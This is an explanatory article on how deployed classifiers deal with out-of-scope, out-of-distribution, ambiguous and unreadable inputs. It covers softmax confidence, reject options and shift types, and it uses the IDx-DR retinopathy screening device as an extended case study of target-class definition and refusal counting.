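# Narrow target classes and explicit rules for unfamiliar inputs in deployed classifiers

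## What a classifier does with inputs it was not built for

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, called the label set. The input may be a photograph, a sound recording, a scanned page or a sentence, and the label set may have two entries or several thousand. Eye clinics use classifiers on photographs of the retina, ecologists use them on pictures from automatic cameras, and car makers use them to recognise road signs in video. Developers build a classifier from examples of the inputs they expect, but users also give it other kinds of input.

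Warden, in *What Image Classifiers Can Do About Unknown Objects*, describes a mobile app for detecting plant diseases, from a team named Plant Village, that did well on leaves but reported a damaged crop when someone pointed it at a computer keyboard. Warden had seen the same problem earlier at Jetpac, a company that handed people demonstration phones running AlexNet, an image classifier with the 1,000 labels of the ImageNet competition. When people aimed the phones at their own faces, the classifier returned "oxygen mask" or "seat belt", because it had no label for people and most training pictures of masks and seat belts had faces in them. It labeled a plate "toilet seat" because it had no label for plates either, and the closest white, round object on the list was a toilet.

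A classifier with only two labels, cat and dog, will give one of them to a photograph of an aeroplane, even though neither fits, and it may do so with high confidence. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use this simple example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*.

### From raw scores to a forced choice

Most image classifiers are neural networks: long chains of arithmetic whose internal settings the developers adjust, on thousands of labelled examples, until the outputs match the labels. For each input the network produces one number per label, the raw score or logit. Raw scores can be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax function then converts them into probabilities. With K labels and raw scores z₁ to z_K, label k receives

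pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

where exp(z) is the constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. Since exp(z) is always positive, every label gets a probability above zero. Since all the labels share one denominator, their probabilities add up to exactly 1. The classifier returns the label with the largest probability, and people usually refer to that largest probability as the classifier's confidence.

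Suppose a clear photograph of a cat gets raw scores of 5 for cat and 2 for dog. The exponentials are 148.4 and 7.4, which sum to 155.8, so the probabilities are 0.953 for cat and 0.047 for dog. Now suppose the aeroplane gets −4 for cat and −7 for dog. Both scores are low, as one might hope for a picture with no animal in it, but the exponentials are 0.0183 and 0.0009, and the probabilities are again 0.953 and 0.047. Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores. Subtracting 9 from both scores divides the numerator and denominator by the same amount, so the probabilities do not change.

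The score "cat, 0.953" only compares cat with dog, because the classifier divides all the probability between those two labels and has no label for "neither". An even split of 0.5 and 0.5 comes closest to indicating "don't know", but a developer who sees one cannot tell whether the photograph showed an aeroplane or an animal that could have been either a cat or a dog.

Some detection methods use the raw scores before softmax discards their overall level, but nothing in the training makes the aeroplane's raw scores low. The network learns features that separate cats from dogs. If the aeroplane shares one of those features (a pointed outline, say), its raw scores can be 5 and 2, just like the cat's. Li and colleagues showed this kind of failure by training a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then testing it on dogs. The network's internal representations of the dogs largely overlapped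 with those of the cats. A detector that measured distance from the training examples reached an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen familiar image as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

Real systems show the same high confidence. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited a standard collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, including letter, invoice and resume. They tested nine models trained on that collection on pages that belonged to none of the categories. The models' average probability for their top label ranged from 0.82 to 0.93, whereas an even spread would put 0.0625 on each label. On pages that did belong to a category but came from sources other than the training collection, the averages ranged from 0.88 to 0.99. Each model's two averages differ, but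 someone who saw a single page labelled "invoice, 0.90" could infer very little from the number about whether the page was an invoice or belonged to none of the categories.

### Training, deployment and the confidence threshold

Training examples come from a training distribution, which describes which kinds of input occur, how often, and with which labels. Inputs in daily use come from a deployment distribution. Developers often assume that the two are the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) describe this as the closed-world assumption in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. When the assumption holds, the forced choice is harmless. For example, a classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs does not need a "neither" option if it only receives cats and dogs.

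The assumption can fail even when every label is sensible. Warden points out that a network's outputs reflect the label frequencies in its training data. If an animal classifier whose labels include penguins is used in the Amazon jungle, presumably every penguin it reports will be a mistake. The usual repair is to estimate how common each label is where the classifier is used and correct the outputs accordingly. This redistributes probability among the labels but still assigns none to the possibility that no label applies.

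The simplest way to let a classifier return nothing is to put a threshold on its confidence. In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) write this as a rule: if the largest probability is below a threshold t, return a special symbol that means "no label"; otherwise, return the top label. A gate is a check like this one, which determines whether the classifier's label is used. A refusal is a result with no target class (also called rejection or abstention in the technical literature), and a deferral is a refusal that passes the case to a named person or system.

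The classifier's confidence on the aeroplane is 0.953, so the aeroplane passes the gate when the threshold t is 0.9. Raising t to 0.96 stops the aeroplane, but it also stops the clear photograph of the cat, which has the same confidence. A higher threshold reduces errors by answering fewer inputs, and it works only to the extent that wrong answers have lower confidence than right ones.

For the label "cat", a false positive is an input that receives the label but is not a cat, such as the aeroplane. A false negative is a cat that does not receive the label, because the classifier returned "dog" or a gate refused the picture. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds runways in images from landing aircraft, with a computed confidence threshold of 0.695. A higher threshold would remove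 some false positives but also some correctly detected runways.

Researchers disagree on which of the gate's outcomes to count as positive. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, count a rejection as positive, so a false positive is a good input that the gate turned away. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, count a familiar input as positive, so a false positive is an unfamiliar input that got through. Under the first convention, a false positive rate of 60% means the gate rejects most good inputs and the product is useless; under the second, it means the gate accepts most unfamiliar inputs and the product is dangerous.

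### Four kinds of difficult input

People often use the word "unusual" for four kinds of input that a classifier handles badly, though each has a different cause and calls for a different response.

**Out-of-scope inputs.** The scope of a classifier is the set of inputs and conditions of use for which it is meant to give an answer. Engineers of cars and aircraft use a near equivalent, the operational design domain. Dario and colleagues cite the definition from EASA, the European aviation regulator, which covers the operating conditions a component is designed for, including restrictions on environment, place and time of day. An input is out of scope if no label fits it or if it breaks a condition of use. When no label fits, every answer is wrong. Guérin and colleagues give the example of a frog shown to a cat-or-dog classifier. When the input only breaks a condition, the answer may well be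 right, but nobody has shown that it can be trusted. People decide the scope, so it changes when someone rewrites the specification, even if the network and the world stay the same.

An **out-of-distribution (OOD) input** comes from a different distribution than the training data. This definition is hard to apply to a single photograph, because a distribution describes a whole population. Guérin and colleagues illustrate the problem by brightening the test photographs of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Accuracy was 93.7% on the original pictures and 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. The definition doesn't determine at which factor the pictures became OOD, so someone has to choose. They argue that, strictly, only the training examples are in-distribution beyond doubt. In practice, researchers treat the test portion of the same collection as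 in-distribution and some other collection, or a distorted copy, as OOD. Guérin and colleagues also consider a sharper definition, under which a set of images is OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a level fixed in advance. But this definition applies to sets and depends on the particular model, so it cannot settle whether a single picture is OOD.

An **ambiguous input** is in scope, but the available evidence does not settle between two or more labels. For example, a close-up of brown fur may come from a cat or a dog. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, stress that more training data will not always help. If cats and dogs produce the same close-up, the information needed to tell them apart is outside the frame. They also count as ambiguity the regions where the chosen type of model is too simple to follow the true boundary between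 classes. A better model could fix this second problem without new pictures.

**Unreadable inputs.** An unreadable input has lost so much of its signal that nobody can tell from it which label fits, or whether any does. The lens cap may have been on, the file may be damaged, or the focus may have failed. Hendrickx and colleagues mention broken sensors as one source of inputs unlike the training data. An ambiguous picture still narrows the possibilities, since brown fur rules out aeroplanes, whereas a black frame does not. An unreadable photograph may still be of an in-scope animal, such as a cat, so the obvious response is to take another.

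A single confidence score does not distinguish these kinds. Li and colleagues separate uncertainty about which label is right from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the training distribution at all, and they show that either can occur without the other. Many ImageNet photographs contain several of the labelled objects, so models are unsure which label to give them even though the photographs come from the training distribution. Using the models' uncertainty to tell these photographs from images of classes outside the label set gave an AUROC of only around 0.6. Conversely, all the uncertainty-based methods they tried did about as well as chance at flagging pictures of striped textures, a class that is not among the ImageNet labels.

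Some methods do distinguish inputs that fit several labels from inputs that fit none. One is conformal prediction, which Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues turn into a classifier that can refuse to answer. The developer picks a tolerated error rate, say 5%. For each label, the method assumes the label is correct and measures how strange the new input would be with that label, compared with earlier examples. The label's p-value is the share of examples at least as strange, and the method keeps the label if its p-value exceeds 5%. In a system with two labels, if one label remains, the system returns it. If both remain, the input is ambiguous. If neither remains, the input looks unlike anything the system has data on.

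The p-values do not have to add up to 1, so "neither" is a possible answer. However, some ordinary cats will be left with no label, as part of the 5%. The method is also only as good as its measure of strangeness. If that measure is the softmax output, an aeroplane with 0.953 for cat looks like a very typical cat.

### New things and familiar things that look different

Researchers divide OOD inputs further by what has changed between training and deployment. Here P is the training distribution, Q is the deployment distribution, x is an input and y is its correct label. Yang and colleagues define the two standard cases as follows.

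- In a covariate shift the inputs change, so P(x) ≠ Q(x), but the link from input to label does not, so P(y|x) = Q(y|x). A known kind of thing looks different. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then works at night.
- In a semantic shift the new inputs belong to classes that had no examples in training. The set of training labels and the set of new labels have no member in common. A new kind of thing has arrived.

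*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as two independent axes, so an input can shift along either or both. A wolf photographed in the same gardens and light as the training dogs differs from them almost purely along the semantic axis, while an aeroplane differs along both. *COOkeD* (2025) uses this distinction to explain the common terms near-OOD and far-OOD. Near-OOD collections differ from the training data only in their classes, while far-OOD collections also look different overall, which makes them easier to spot. Results on far-OOD inputs are therefore a poor guide to results on near-OOD inputs.

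Researchers disagree on which of these inputs count as OOD. *COOkeD* treats an input with a covariate shift as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to handle it. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) counts unfamiliar scenarios as OOD, as well as unfamiliar classes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) includes both covariate and semantic shifts, but defines a semantic shift as a change in the relation between input and label, and gives the example of a fox that resembles a dog. A cat at night is therefore in-distribution in one paper and OOD in another, so detection rates from different papers may not measure the same thing.

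The disagreement matters in practice because a classifier that still recognises cats at night is more useful than one that refuses them all. Li and colleagues observe that network designers work hard to keep outputs the same when an input's appearance changes, which conflicts with using those outputs to detect changed appearance. There is no such conflict for an aeroplane, since "cat" is wrong however robust the classifier is. Yang and colleagues found that the detectors they tested responded more strongly to changed appearance (covariate shift) than to new classes, although the reverse would be more convenient.

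The line between the two shifts also depends on what each label covers. Yang and colleagues imagine a classifier for dogs and vehicles that is shown a cat. Taken literally, the labels make the cat a new class. But the network may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, since that was enough to get the training examples right. For such a network, the cat is an odd-looking member of a class it already covers. The training data alone do not show whether the developers wanted a class for dogs or for all animals, so someone has to write down what "dog" means.

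### The definitions applied to hard cases

We can test these terms by giving the cat-or-dog classifier a specification. "Cat" means a domestic cat and "dog" means a domestic dog. The scope is photographs that show a cat or a dog, taken at any hour with either of two approved camera models. The training pictures are sharp daytime photographs from those two camera models, and a few show more than one animal.

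| Input | In scope? | Statistically familiar? | Kind of difficulty | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | No: no label fits | No | Semantic shift, far | Refuse |
| Wolf | No: not a domestic dog | No, though it looks close | Semantic shift, near | Refuse, or defer to someone who knows wolves |
| Cartoon cat | No: not a photograph | No | Covariate shift | Refuse; if users want drawings, widen the scope and test |
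| Cat at night, approved camera | Yes | No | Covariate shift | Answer if night-time tests support it; otherwise defer |
| Cat and dog together | Yes | Yes | Ambiguous: both labels fit | Ask for a picture of one animal |
| Badly blurred cat | Cannot be judged from the picture | No | Unreadable | Ask for a new photograph |
| Clear cat, unapproved camera with similar pictures | No: breaks a condition of use | Yes | Out of scope only | Refuse until someone has tested that camera |

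Several of these entries would change if the specification were worded differently. If "dog" covered the whole dog family, the wolf would be in scope, and its appearance would be a covariate shift within a known class. If the scope included drawings, the cartoon cat would be in scope despite looking different. Li and colleagues list the change from natural images to cartoons as a covariate shift, since a drawn cat is still a cat. "Cat" is therefore the correct label, but the operator may not want the classifier to label drawings at all.

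The photograph of a cat with a dog does not quite fit the definition of ambiguity. It clearly supports both labels, but the classifier can give only one. A rule of one animal per picture would make the photograph an out-of-scope input. This is probably the better fix, because the user then learns what to change.

A slightly blurred picture of a cat is a covariate shift, because the picture looks different but the correct label is still "cat". With enough blur, it is no longer clear that there is a correct label, so the picture no longer clearly counts as a covariate shift. At that point, there is no useful answer to whether the classifier "should have" recognised the animal. Guérin and colleagues question whether a heavily brightened dog in their CIFAR-10 pictures still has a correct label, and do not claim to know the answer.

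The cat at night and the cat from the unapproved camera show that being in scope and being in distribution are separate properties. The night-time cat is OOD but in scope, so a system that refused it as unfamiliar would fail at a job its specification includes. To measure how much accuracy can drop on such inputs, Larson and Leach collected 1,002 recent pages that belong to the same 16 categories as the old scans but come from elsewhere. Seven models that classify pages by their appearance were 21.6 to 27.9 percentage points less accurate on these pages than on the usual test pages, while BERT and RoBERTa, which read only the text, lost 5.7 and 3.7 points. Some of the loss came from the many errors in the original training labels rather than from the shift. After the researchers corrected the labels, the gap for the image models shrank to between 9.0 and 19.7 points.

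The cat from the unapproved camera is out of scope, but the picture is statistically ordinary, so no score computed from it can flag the input. Only a written rule that reads the camera model from the file would catch it. Dario and colleagues found a close parallel in a public collection of synthetic runway images. They had specified the range of positions and angles from which an aircraft approaches a runway, and only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, about 64%, fell inside it. A model trained on the full collection would treat the other 36% as normal, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs would not flag them, although the system was never meant to operate from those positions and angles. The researchers removed those images before training. They note that in theory an in-distribution input can lie outside the operating domain and an out-of-distribution input inside it. They draw the training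 distribution as a subset of the domain only because developers are supposed to collect their data that way.

A classifier can still mislabel an input that is in scope and statistically familiar. Guérin and colleagues use the term model scope for the set of inputs that a particular model labels correctly, which differs from the scope in a specification. An ordinary daytime picture of a cat is outside the model scope if the network gets it wrong, and a very bright picture is inside it if the network gets it right. A monitor cannot check this during use, because it would need to know the right answer already. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) gives a related term, "out-of-model-scope", a narrower meaning that a monitor could check. Under that definition, an input is out of model scope when the network's internal representation of it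 lacks the features on which the network's output has been shown to rely. This check is useful because an image can look valid and yield a confident output even when those features are missing.

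## Defining a target class precisely

A target class is a label together with the written criteria for what counts as an instance of it. Suppose a clinic wants software that sorts photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, into "eye disease" and "no eye disease". It hires two experienced ophthalmologists to label the training examples. They will still disagree on many photographs, because nobody has told them what unit they are judging, how much disease is enough, what evidence settles a dispute, which patients belong in the collection, what makes a photograph acceptable, or what will happen to a patient who gets the label.

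### What a definition has to fix

The unit is whatever receives the label. Suppose a patient has damaged blood vessels in the left eye and a healthy right eye, and there are two photographs of each. An ophthalmologist who labels each photograph would mark two as diseased, but one who labels the patient would mark all four as diseased. The choice of unit also affects how many errors a classifier appears to make. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) compared a program that grades diabetic eye damage with ophthalmologists' examinations at a German diabetes hospital. The program gives one grade per patient, and for 26 patients that grade was milder than the ophthalmologist's grade for the worse eye. For 10 of them, it matched the ophthalmologist's grade for the better eye.

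The definition also needs an inclusion threshold. Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, and its earliest visible sign is the microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a vessel wall. Two ophthalmologists who agree that a photograph shows a single microaneurysm can still label it differently, one as eye disease because the damage has begun and the other as no eye disease because nobody would treat it.

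A reference standard is the procedure whose result counts as the truth. It matters most when instruments give different results. In diabetic macular oedema, fluid thickens the macula, the central part of the retina. Optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that shows the retina in cross-section, measures the thickness directly. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports 19 people whose scans showed thickening at the centre of the macula. Expert readers using photographs found oedema in only 6 of them. An annotator with the scans and one with the photographs would therefore disagree about the other 13.

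Experts also disagree when they look at the same photographs. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, three ophthalmologists graded the eyes of 335 patients and agreed unanimously on 58% of the eyes. Two of the three agreed on another 38%, leaving about 4% with no majority. A reference standard therefore has to specify the grading scale, the number of readers and how they resolve disagreements. The choice of scale alone can greatly change a classifier's results. In a Dutch study described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, one system's sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it detected, was 91% under one set of grading criteria and 68% under another.

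The population determines which cases annotators have to label. Laser treatment for retinopathy leaves scars, and a treated patient may have scars but no active disease. One ophthalmologist will label the scars as eye disease and another as evidence of successful treatment. This disagreement does not arise if the definition covers only people who have never had treatment. Defining the population can also give annotators information that the picture lacks. Bleeding in the retina can come from diabetes or high blood pressure, so an annotator who must decide whether the damage is diabetic needs to know whether the patient has diabetes.

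Capture conditions specify the camera, the number of photographs, the part of the retina they must show and their minimum quality. Without these conditions, one annotator might label a hazy photograph "no eye disease", meaning that none is visible, while another declines to judge. They can also disagree about a sharp photograph that shows only the centre of the retina, if one suspects bleeding outside the frame.

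The last component is the action that each label triggers. An ophthalmologist will probably label a doubtful case "eye disease" if they believe the label leads to an extra check-up, but probably not if they believe it leads to surgery. Developers can also use the action to choose a threshold, since a good place for it is where the recommended care changes.

### The target class of IDx-DR

The program in the German study was IDx-DR, which its maker, Digital Diagnostics, now sells as LumineticsCore. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) permitted its sale in April 2018 and described it as the first medical device to use artificial intelligence to detect more than a mild level of diabetic eye disease (FDA, 2018). It is autonomous, so staff in an ordinary doctor's office can act on its result without a specialist reading the photographs.

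Abràmoff and colleagues evaluated a classifier that detects "more than mild diabetic retinopathy", which they define as level 35 or higher on the ETDRS scale, diabetic macular oedema, or both, in at least one eye. Each patient therefore gets one label, based on the worse eye.

The ETDRS scale takes its name from the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study. Trained readers assign each eye a level according to the damage they see. The numbers only rank the levels, so level 20 is not twice as bad as level 10, and some numbers, such as 40, are not used. Hunfeld and colleagues translate the levels into everyday grades: level 10 is no retinopathy, 20 is mild, 35, 43 and 47 are moderate, and 53 to 85 are severe. The threshold therefore falls between levels 20 and 35.

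The recommended care also changes at this point. Abràmoff and colleagues cite American Academy of Ophthalmology guidelines that recommend yearly checks for people with no retinopathy or mild retinopathy, more frequent checks for people with moderate retinopathy, and seeing a specialist at once for people with anything worse or with oedema.

On an OCT scan, oedema at the centre of the macula is defined as an average thickness above 300 micrometres in a circle 1 millimetre wide. A second definition, for photographs, depends on how close the thickening or fatty deposits are to the centre. The trial used the photographic definition for its main results and added the scans in a second analysis.

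Descriptions of the product can easily leave out the threshold. The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reported that the device had correctly identified "mild diabetic retinopathy" 87.4% of the time. Someone with only mild retinopathy falls below the threshold, so the correct output is "not detected".

In the United States the intended population is adults aged 22 or older who have a diagnosis of diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy. The only approved camera is the Topcon NW400. An operator takes two colour photographs of each eye, one centred on the macula and one on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, a database entry that reproduces a 2022 filing with the FDA, lists three outputs:

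- "More than mild diabetic retinopathy detected": refer the patient to an eye care professional.
- "More than mild diabetic retinopathy not detected": screen the patient again in 12 months.
- "Insufficient image quality": the program gives no diagnostic result.

The first two outputs make up the label set. The third is a refusal, and it comes from a separate gate that checks focus, exposure, colour balance and whether the photographs show the right part of the retina.

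### Who and what the FDA's limitations exclude

The FDA attached a long list of limitations to the authorisation. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the agency's 2018 decision summary, which covers the excluded diseases and images. The current US version of Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* repeats these and adds the patients on whom doctors should not use the system. Together they exclude:

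- patients who report blurred vision, floaters or vision loss that glasses cannot correct;
- pregnant patients, in whom retinopathy can worsen quickly;
- patients with a diagnosis of macular oedema, severe or proliferative retinopathy, radiation damage to the retina or a blocked retinal vein;
- patients who have had laser treatment of the retina, injections into the eye or retinal surgery;
- patients for whom the photography itself is unsuitable, because of sensitivity to light, recent photodynamic therapy or medication that causes photosensitivity;
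- every other disease, with a specific warning that the system does not screen for glaucoma, and diabetes itself;
- photographs that are poor, not in colour, scanned from paper, taken with another camera, or of anything other than a retina.

Most of the exclusions that concern patients match the trial's entry criteria, so they mark the limits of what the trial tested. Pregnancy, however, is on the current list but not among the trial's published exclusions. Someone has to ask patients whether they are pregnant or see floaters, because a photograph cannot show either.

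The camera restriction matters because another camera can produce pictures with different colours, sharpness and field of view, and the trial provides no evidence about such pictures. Other companies face the same restriction. Ophthalmology Breaking News' *AEYE Health and Topcon Healthcare Announce Results of Autonomous Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* describes a competing program that the FDA had cleared for the NW400. Its maker ran a new study with the NW500, a different Topcon camera, and sought additional clearance for that camera.

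A target class is specific to a deployment, even when the product name is the same. For the European Union, Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* gives the purpose of IDx-DR as detecting diabetic retinopathy in adults with diabetes. That wording omits "more than mild" and allows images from digital fundus cameras in general. The version in the German hospital also returned four grades, while the US version returns two. An accuracy figure from one of these deployments does not apply to the other.

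### The pivotal trial

A pivotal trial is the main study a regulator relies on when deciding whether to authorise a product. For one such trial, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people who had diabetes but no visual symptoms or known retinopathy, at 10 primary care sites between January and July 2017. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. If the program rejected the photographs, the operator could try up to three times, then widen the pupils with eye drops and try up to three times more.

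A certified photographer then used a different camera to take wide stereoscopic photographs and an OCT scan of each participant's retina. Three readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the program's output. The readers had much more information than the program, because their photographs covered more than twice the area of retina and the stereoscopic view let them judge thickness.

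The researchers say this probably explains part of a large drop from earlier results. An almost identical program had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory collection, where experts set the correct answers using the same flat photographs the program received. A program can match such experts perfectly and still miss anything the photographs don't show.

Sensitivity here is the share of people with more than mild retinopathy who received "detected". Specificity is the share of people without it who received "not detected". Imageability is the share of people with a complete reference grading for whom the program gave either result. It measures coverage, the share of inputs on which a classifier's label is used, where the inputs are in-scope patients.

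| Measure | Result | 95% interval | Bar set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 85% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 82.5% |
| Imageability | 96.1% | 94.6% to 97.3% | 80% |

The sensitivity estimate exceeded the 85% bar, but its interval starts at 81.8%, so the true sensitivity could be slightly below the bar. The formal statistical tests used lower thresholds, and they ruled out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The 80% bar for imageability comes from a separate part of the FDA submission, a plan to show that newly trained operators could capture four good photographs from at least 80% of people.

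The percentages in the table also come from a statistical model. In the raw counts, the classifier was correct for 173 of 198 people with the target condition (87.4%) and 556 of 621 without it (89.5%). Partway through the trial, the researchers began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases, and the model corrects the specificity for this. When they added the OCT scans to the reference standard, sensitivity was 85.9%.

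The program detected everyone at level 43 or higher. Of the 25 people it missed, at most one had oedema on the photographs, so nearly all the misses were at level 35, the first step above the threshold. These are the least urgent cases in the class, but the guidelines still recommend closer follow-up.

The company that made IDx-DR paid for the trial, and the trial's lead researcher was a director and shareholder of the company. An outside contractor kept the program locked and denied the company access to the results until the data were final. That arrangement protects against tampering, but it is not a substitute for a repeat of the trial by people with no stake in the product.

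### How to count patients without a result

Of the 900 people enrolled, 892 completed all the procedures, and 819 of those are included in the sensitivity and specificity figures. For 40 of the 73 who were left out, the reading centre could not complete a grading, so their correct results are unknown. The remaining 33 had a reference grading, but the program returned "insufficient quality".

The researchers tested a worst case in which the program was wrong about all 40 people without a grading. Sensitivity fell to 80.7% and specificity to 89.8%. But the correct answers are known for the 33 ungradable patients, and 10 of them had more than mild retinopathy. Because these patients were left out, the published sensitivity describes only those whose photographs the program accepted. This practice is common. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*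 cites a review in which about 31 studies of retinopathy software had excluded ungradable images from their results.

The fairest way to count these patients depends on what the refusal triggers. If a clinic sends them home with no further plan, each of the 10 is a missed case. If it refers them to a specialist, as the instructions require when a retest is not possible, the 10 reach the right place and the 23 without the condition make an unnecessary visit. (How often such patients actually arrive is the subject of a later section.)

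This choice matters more as the number of refusals grows. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, tested IDx-DR on 1,716 patients. Their study took place at the same German hospital as Hunfeld and colleagues' but covered a longer period, so many patients probably appear in both. The program rejected the photographs of 438 patients (25.5%), and another 133 (7.8%) had no complete set of photographs. Hunfeld and colleagues found similar rates among 875 patients. The program could not analyse the photographs of 26.1%, and 10.5% had no photographs.

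The table below shows the published results under three counting rules. Each cell lists sensitivity, then specificity. Some figures are calculated from the reported counts.

| Patients without a result count as | Abràmoff and colleagues | Poschkamp and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 87.4%, 89.5% | 90.2%, 83.0% |
| Wrong answers | 83.2%, 86.3% | 52.7%, 56.9% |
| Referrals | 88.0%, 86.3% | 94.2%, 56.9% |

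In the US trial, the rule makes a difference of a few percentage points. At the German hospital, the same program detected 165 of 313 patients with more than mild retinopathy, missed 18 and gave no result for 130. Its sensitivity there is 53% if patients without a result count as missed and 94% if they count as detected. A clinic that refers everyone without a result misses only 18 of the 313, but it sends more than half of everyone it screens to a specialist.

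The published counts for the US trial differ slightly. The FDA's 2018 summary gives 33 ungradable patients in one place and 38 in another. The 2022 filing gives 31, only 5 of whom had the target condition. Those counts give a worst-case sensitivity of 85.2%, compared with 83.2% in the table. The differences are small, but they show that refusals were reported much less carefully than answers.

The German figures can't be used to estimate how often the program refuses in US clinics, because the procedures and patients fell outside the US definition. Staff never used eye drops, and under Hunfeld and colleagues' protocol they could not retake photographs that the program had rejected. The patients were in hospital, some were children, and some already had advanced eye disease.

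The capture protocol probably explains much of the difference in refusals. Innolitics reports that in the US trial the program could analyse the first photographs, taken before any retake or eye drops, for only 62.7% of people. That is close to the 63.4% and 66.7% who received a result in the two German studies. Retakes and eye drops then raised the US figure to 96%. The operator's practice also affects the rate. For one medical student in one of the German studies, 46.9% of patients were ungradable on the first day and 0% on the fourth, but the rate was 18.8% after 196 days without practice. A capture condition that names the camera but not the retakes, eye drops and operator training omits much of what produced the 96%.

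### A correct answer for a patient with another disease

A 62-year-old woman with diabetes might have early glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, but no retinopathy and no visual symptoms. If she meets every condition of use and her photographs are sharp, the program should return "more than mild diabetic retinopathy not detected". That result is correct by the definition and would count towards the program's specificity. But if the doctor tells her that the eye test was fine, she may well conclude that her eyes are healthy.

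The pivotal trial included people who may have been in her position. The reading centre noted an enlarged cup in the optic nerve, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 of the 819 people, and the program returned "not detected" for 6 of them. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about a third of such people have some form of glaucoma, which would be about 2 of the 6. Another 26 people had deposits under the retina or thinning of its supporting layer, possible signs of age-related macular degeneration, and half of them received "not detected". The trial was too small to show how often this happens in general, and the paper presents the numbers only as observations.

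The FDA knew about this problem and dealt with it through warnings and follow-up care. Its summary tells patients not to rely on the program for any other disease, and says that people with diabetes should see an eye care provider for glaucoma screening. In assessing the risks, the agency also assumed that patients would continue to see an eye care professional as usual. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan, a health insurer, says in its coverage policy that patients still need complete eye examinations at 40, at 60 and whenever they have symptoms.

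That assumption is weak for the people the program is meant to reach. Abràmoff and colleagues justify screening in primary care by noting that fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. Someone who was not going to have an examination loses nothing from a narrow test and may get an early diagnosis of retinopathy. The test harms a patient who would have had an examination but skips it after hearing "not detected". The trial did not follow patients after the photographs were taken, so it could not measure how many people do this.

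The wording of the result can reduce the risk. "No eye disease" would be false for the woman with glaucoma, and "no diabetic retinopathy" would be false for a patient at level 20. "More than mild diabetic retinopathy not detected; this test does not check for glaucoma or other eye diseases" is accurate for both. It also remains accurate when the program misses the target condition, as it did for 25 of the 581 people (4.3%) who received "not detected" in the trial.

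Developers could instead widen the target to include glaucoma and macular degeneration, but each added disease needs its own threshold, reference standard and action. Abràmoff and colleagues explain that they did not design the trial to test for these diseases because there was not yet evidence that detecting them early helps patients, whereas the evidence for diabetic retinopathy is strong. Without that evidence, it is unclear what a doctor should do with a positive result, and therefore where to set the threshold.

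## When a smaller label set prevents failures

Each new disease added to IDx-DR would bring extra work, which is one reason to keep any classifier's label set short. A shorter set also allows fewer kinds of mistakes, and a small team can test every label and decide what should happen when the classifier assigns it. How well this argument works depends on how the developer shortens the list, because the three ways to do it treat the inputs that lose their label very differently.

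### Merging, dropping and suppressing

Suppose a camera at the edge of a forest photographs a goat, and a classifier assigns the picture probabilities of 0.70 for goat, 0.20 for baboon and 0.10 for duiker, a small forest antelope. The developer wants to remove the label "goat".

**Merging** replaces several labels with one broader label that covers them all. If the developer merges goat and duiker into "hoofed animal", the new label gets a probability of 0.80, and the classifier returns it. The answer is less specific than before, but it is still correct. (SpeciesNet, a wildlife classifier that the next section covers, broadens a label in this way only when the specific one is doubtful, which is a roll-up.)

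**Dropping** removes a class from the task, so goats become out-of-scope inputs, though they still walk past the camera. If the developer only deletes the raw score for goat, softmax divides all the probability between the two remaining labels. The same photograph now gets 0.67 for baboon and 0.33 for duiker, so the classifier reports a baboon. A network never trained on goats might report either baboon or duiker.

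**Suppressing** a label leaves the model unchanged, and the software that displays its output hides that label from the user. The model still computes "goat, 0.70", but the software shows nothing. If the software shows the next-best label instead, the user again sees "baboon".

### Counting the possible mistakes

The simplest and strongest argument for a small label set is that a system cannot return a label it does not have. This guarantee holds for every input, however strange, without any testing, and no confidence threshold can provide it.

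The number of possible confusions between classes also falls quickly as the label set shrinks. A classifier with K labels can mistake each class for any of the K − 1 others, so there are K(K − 1) possible confusions. That makes 2 for two labels, 90 for ten and 4,032 for 64.

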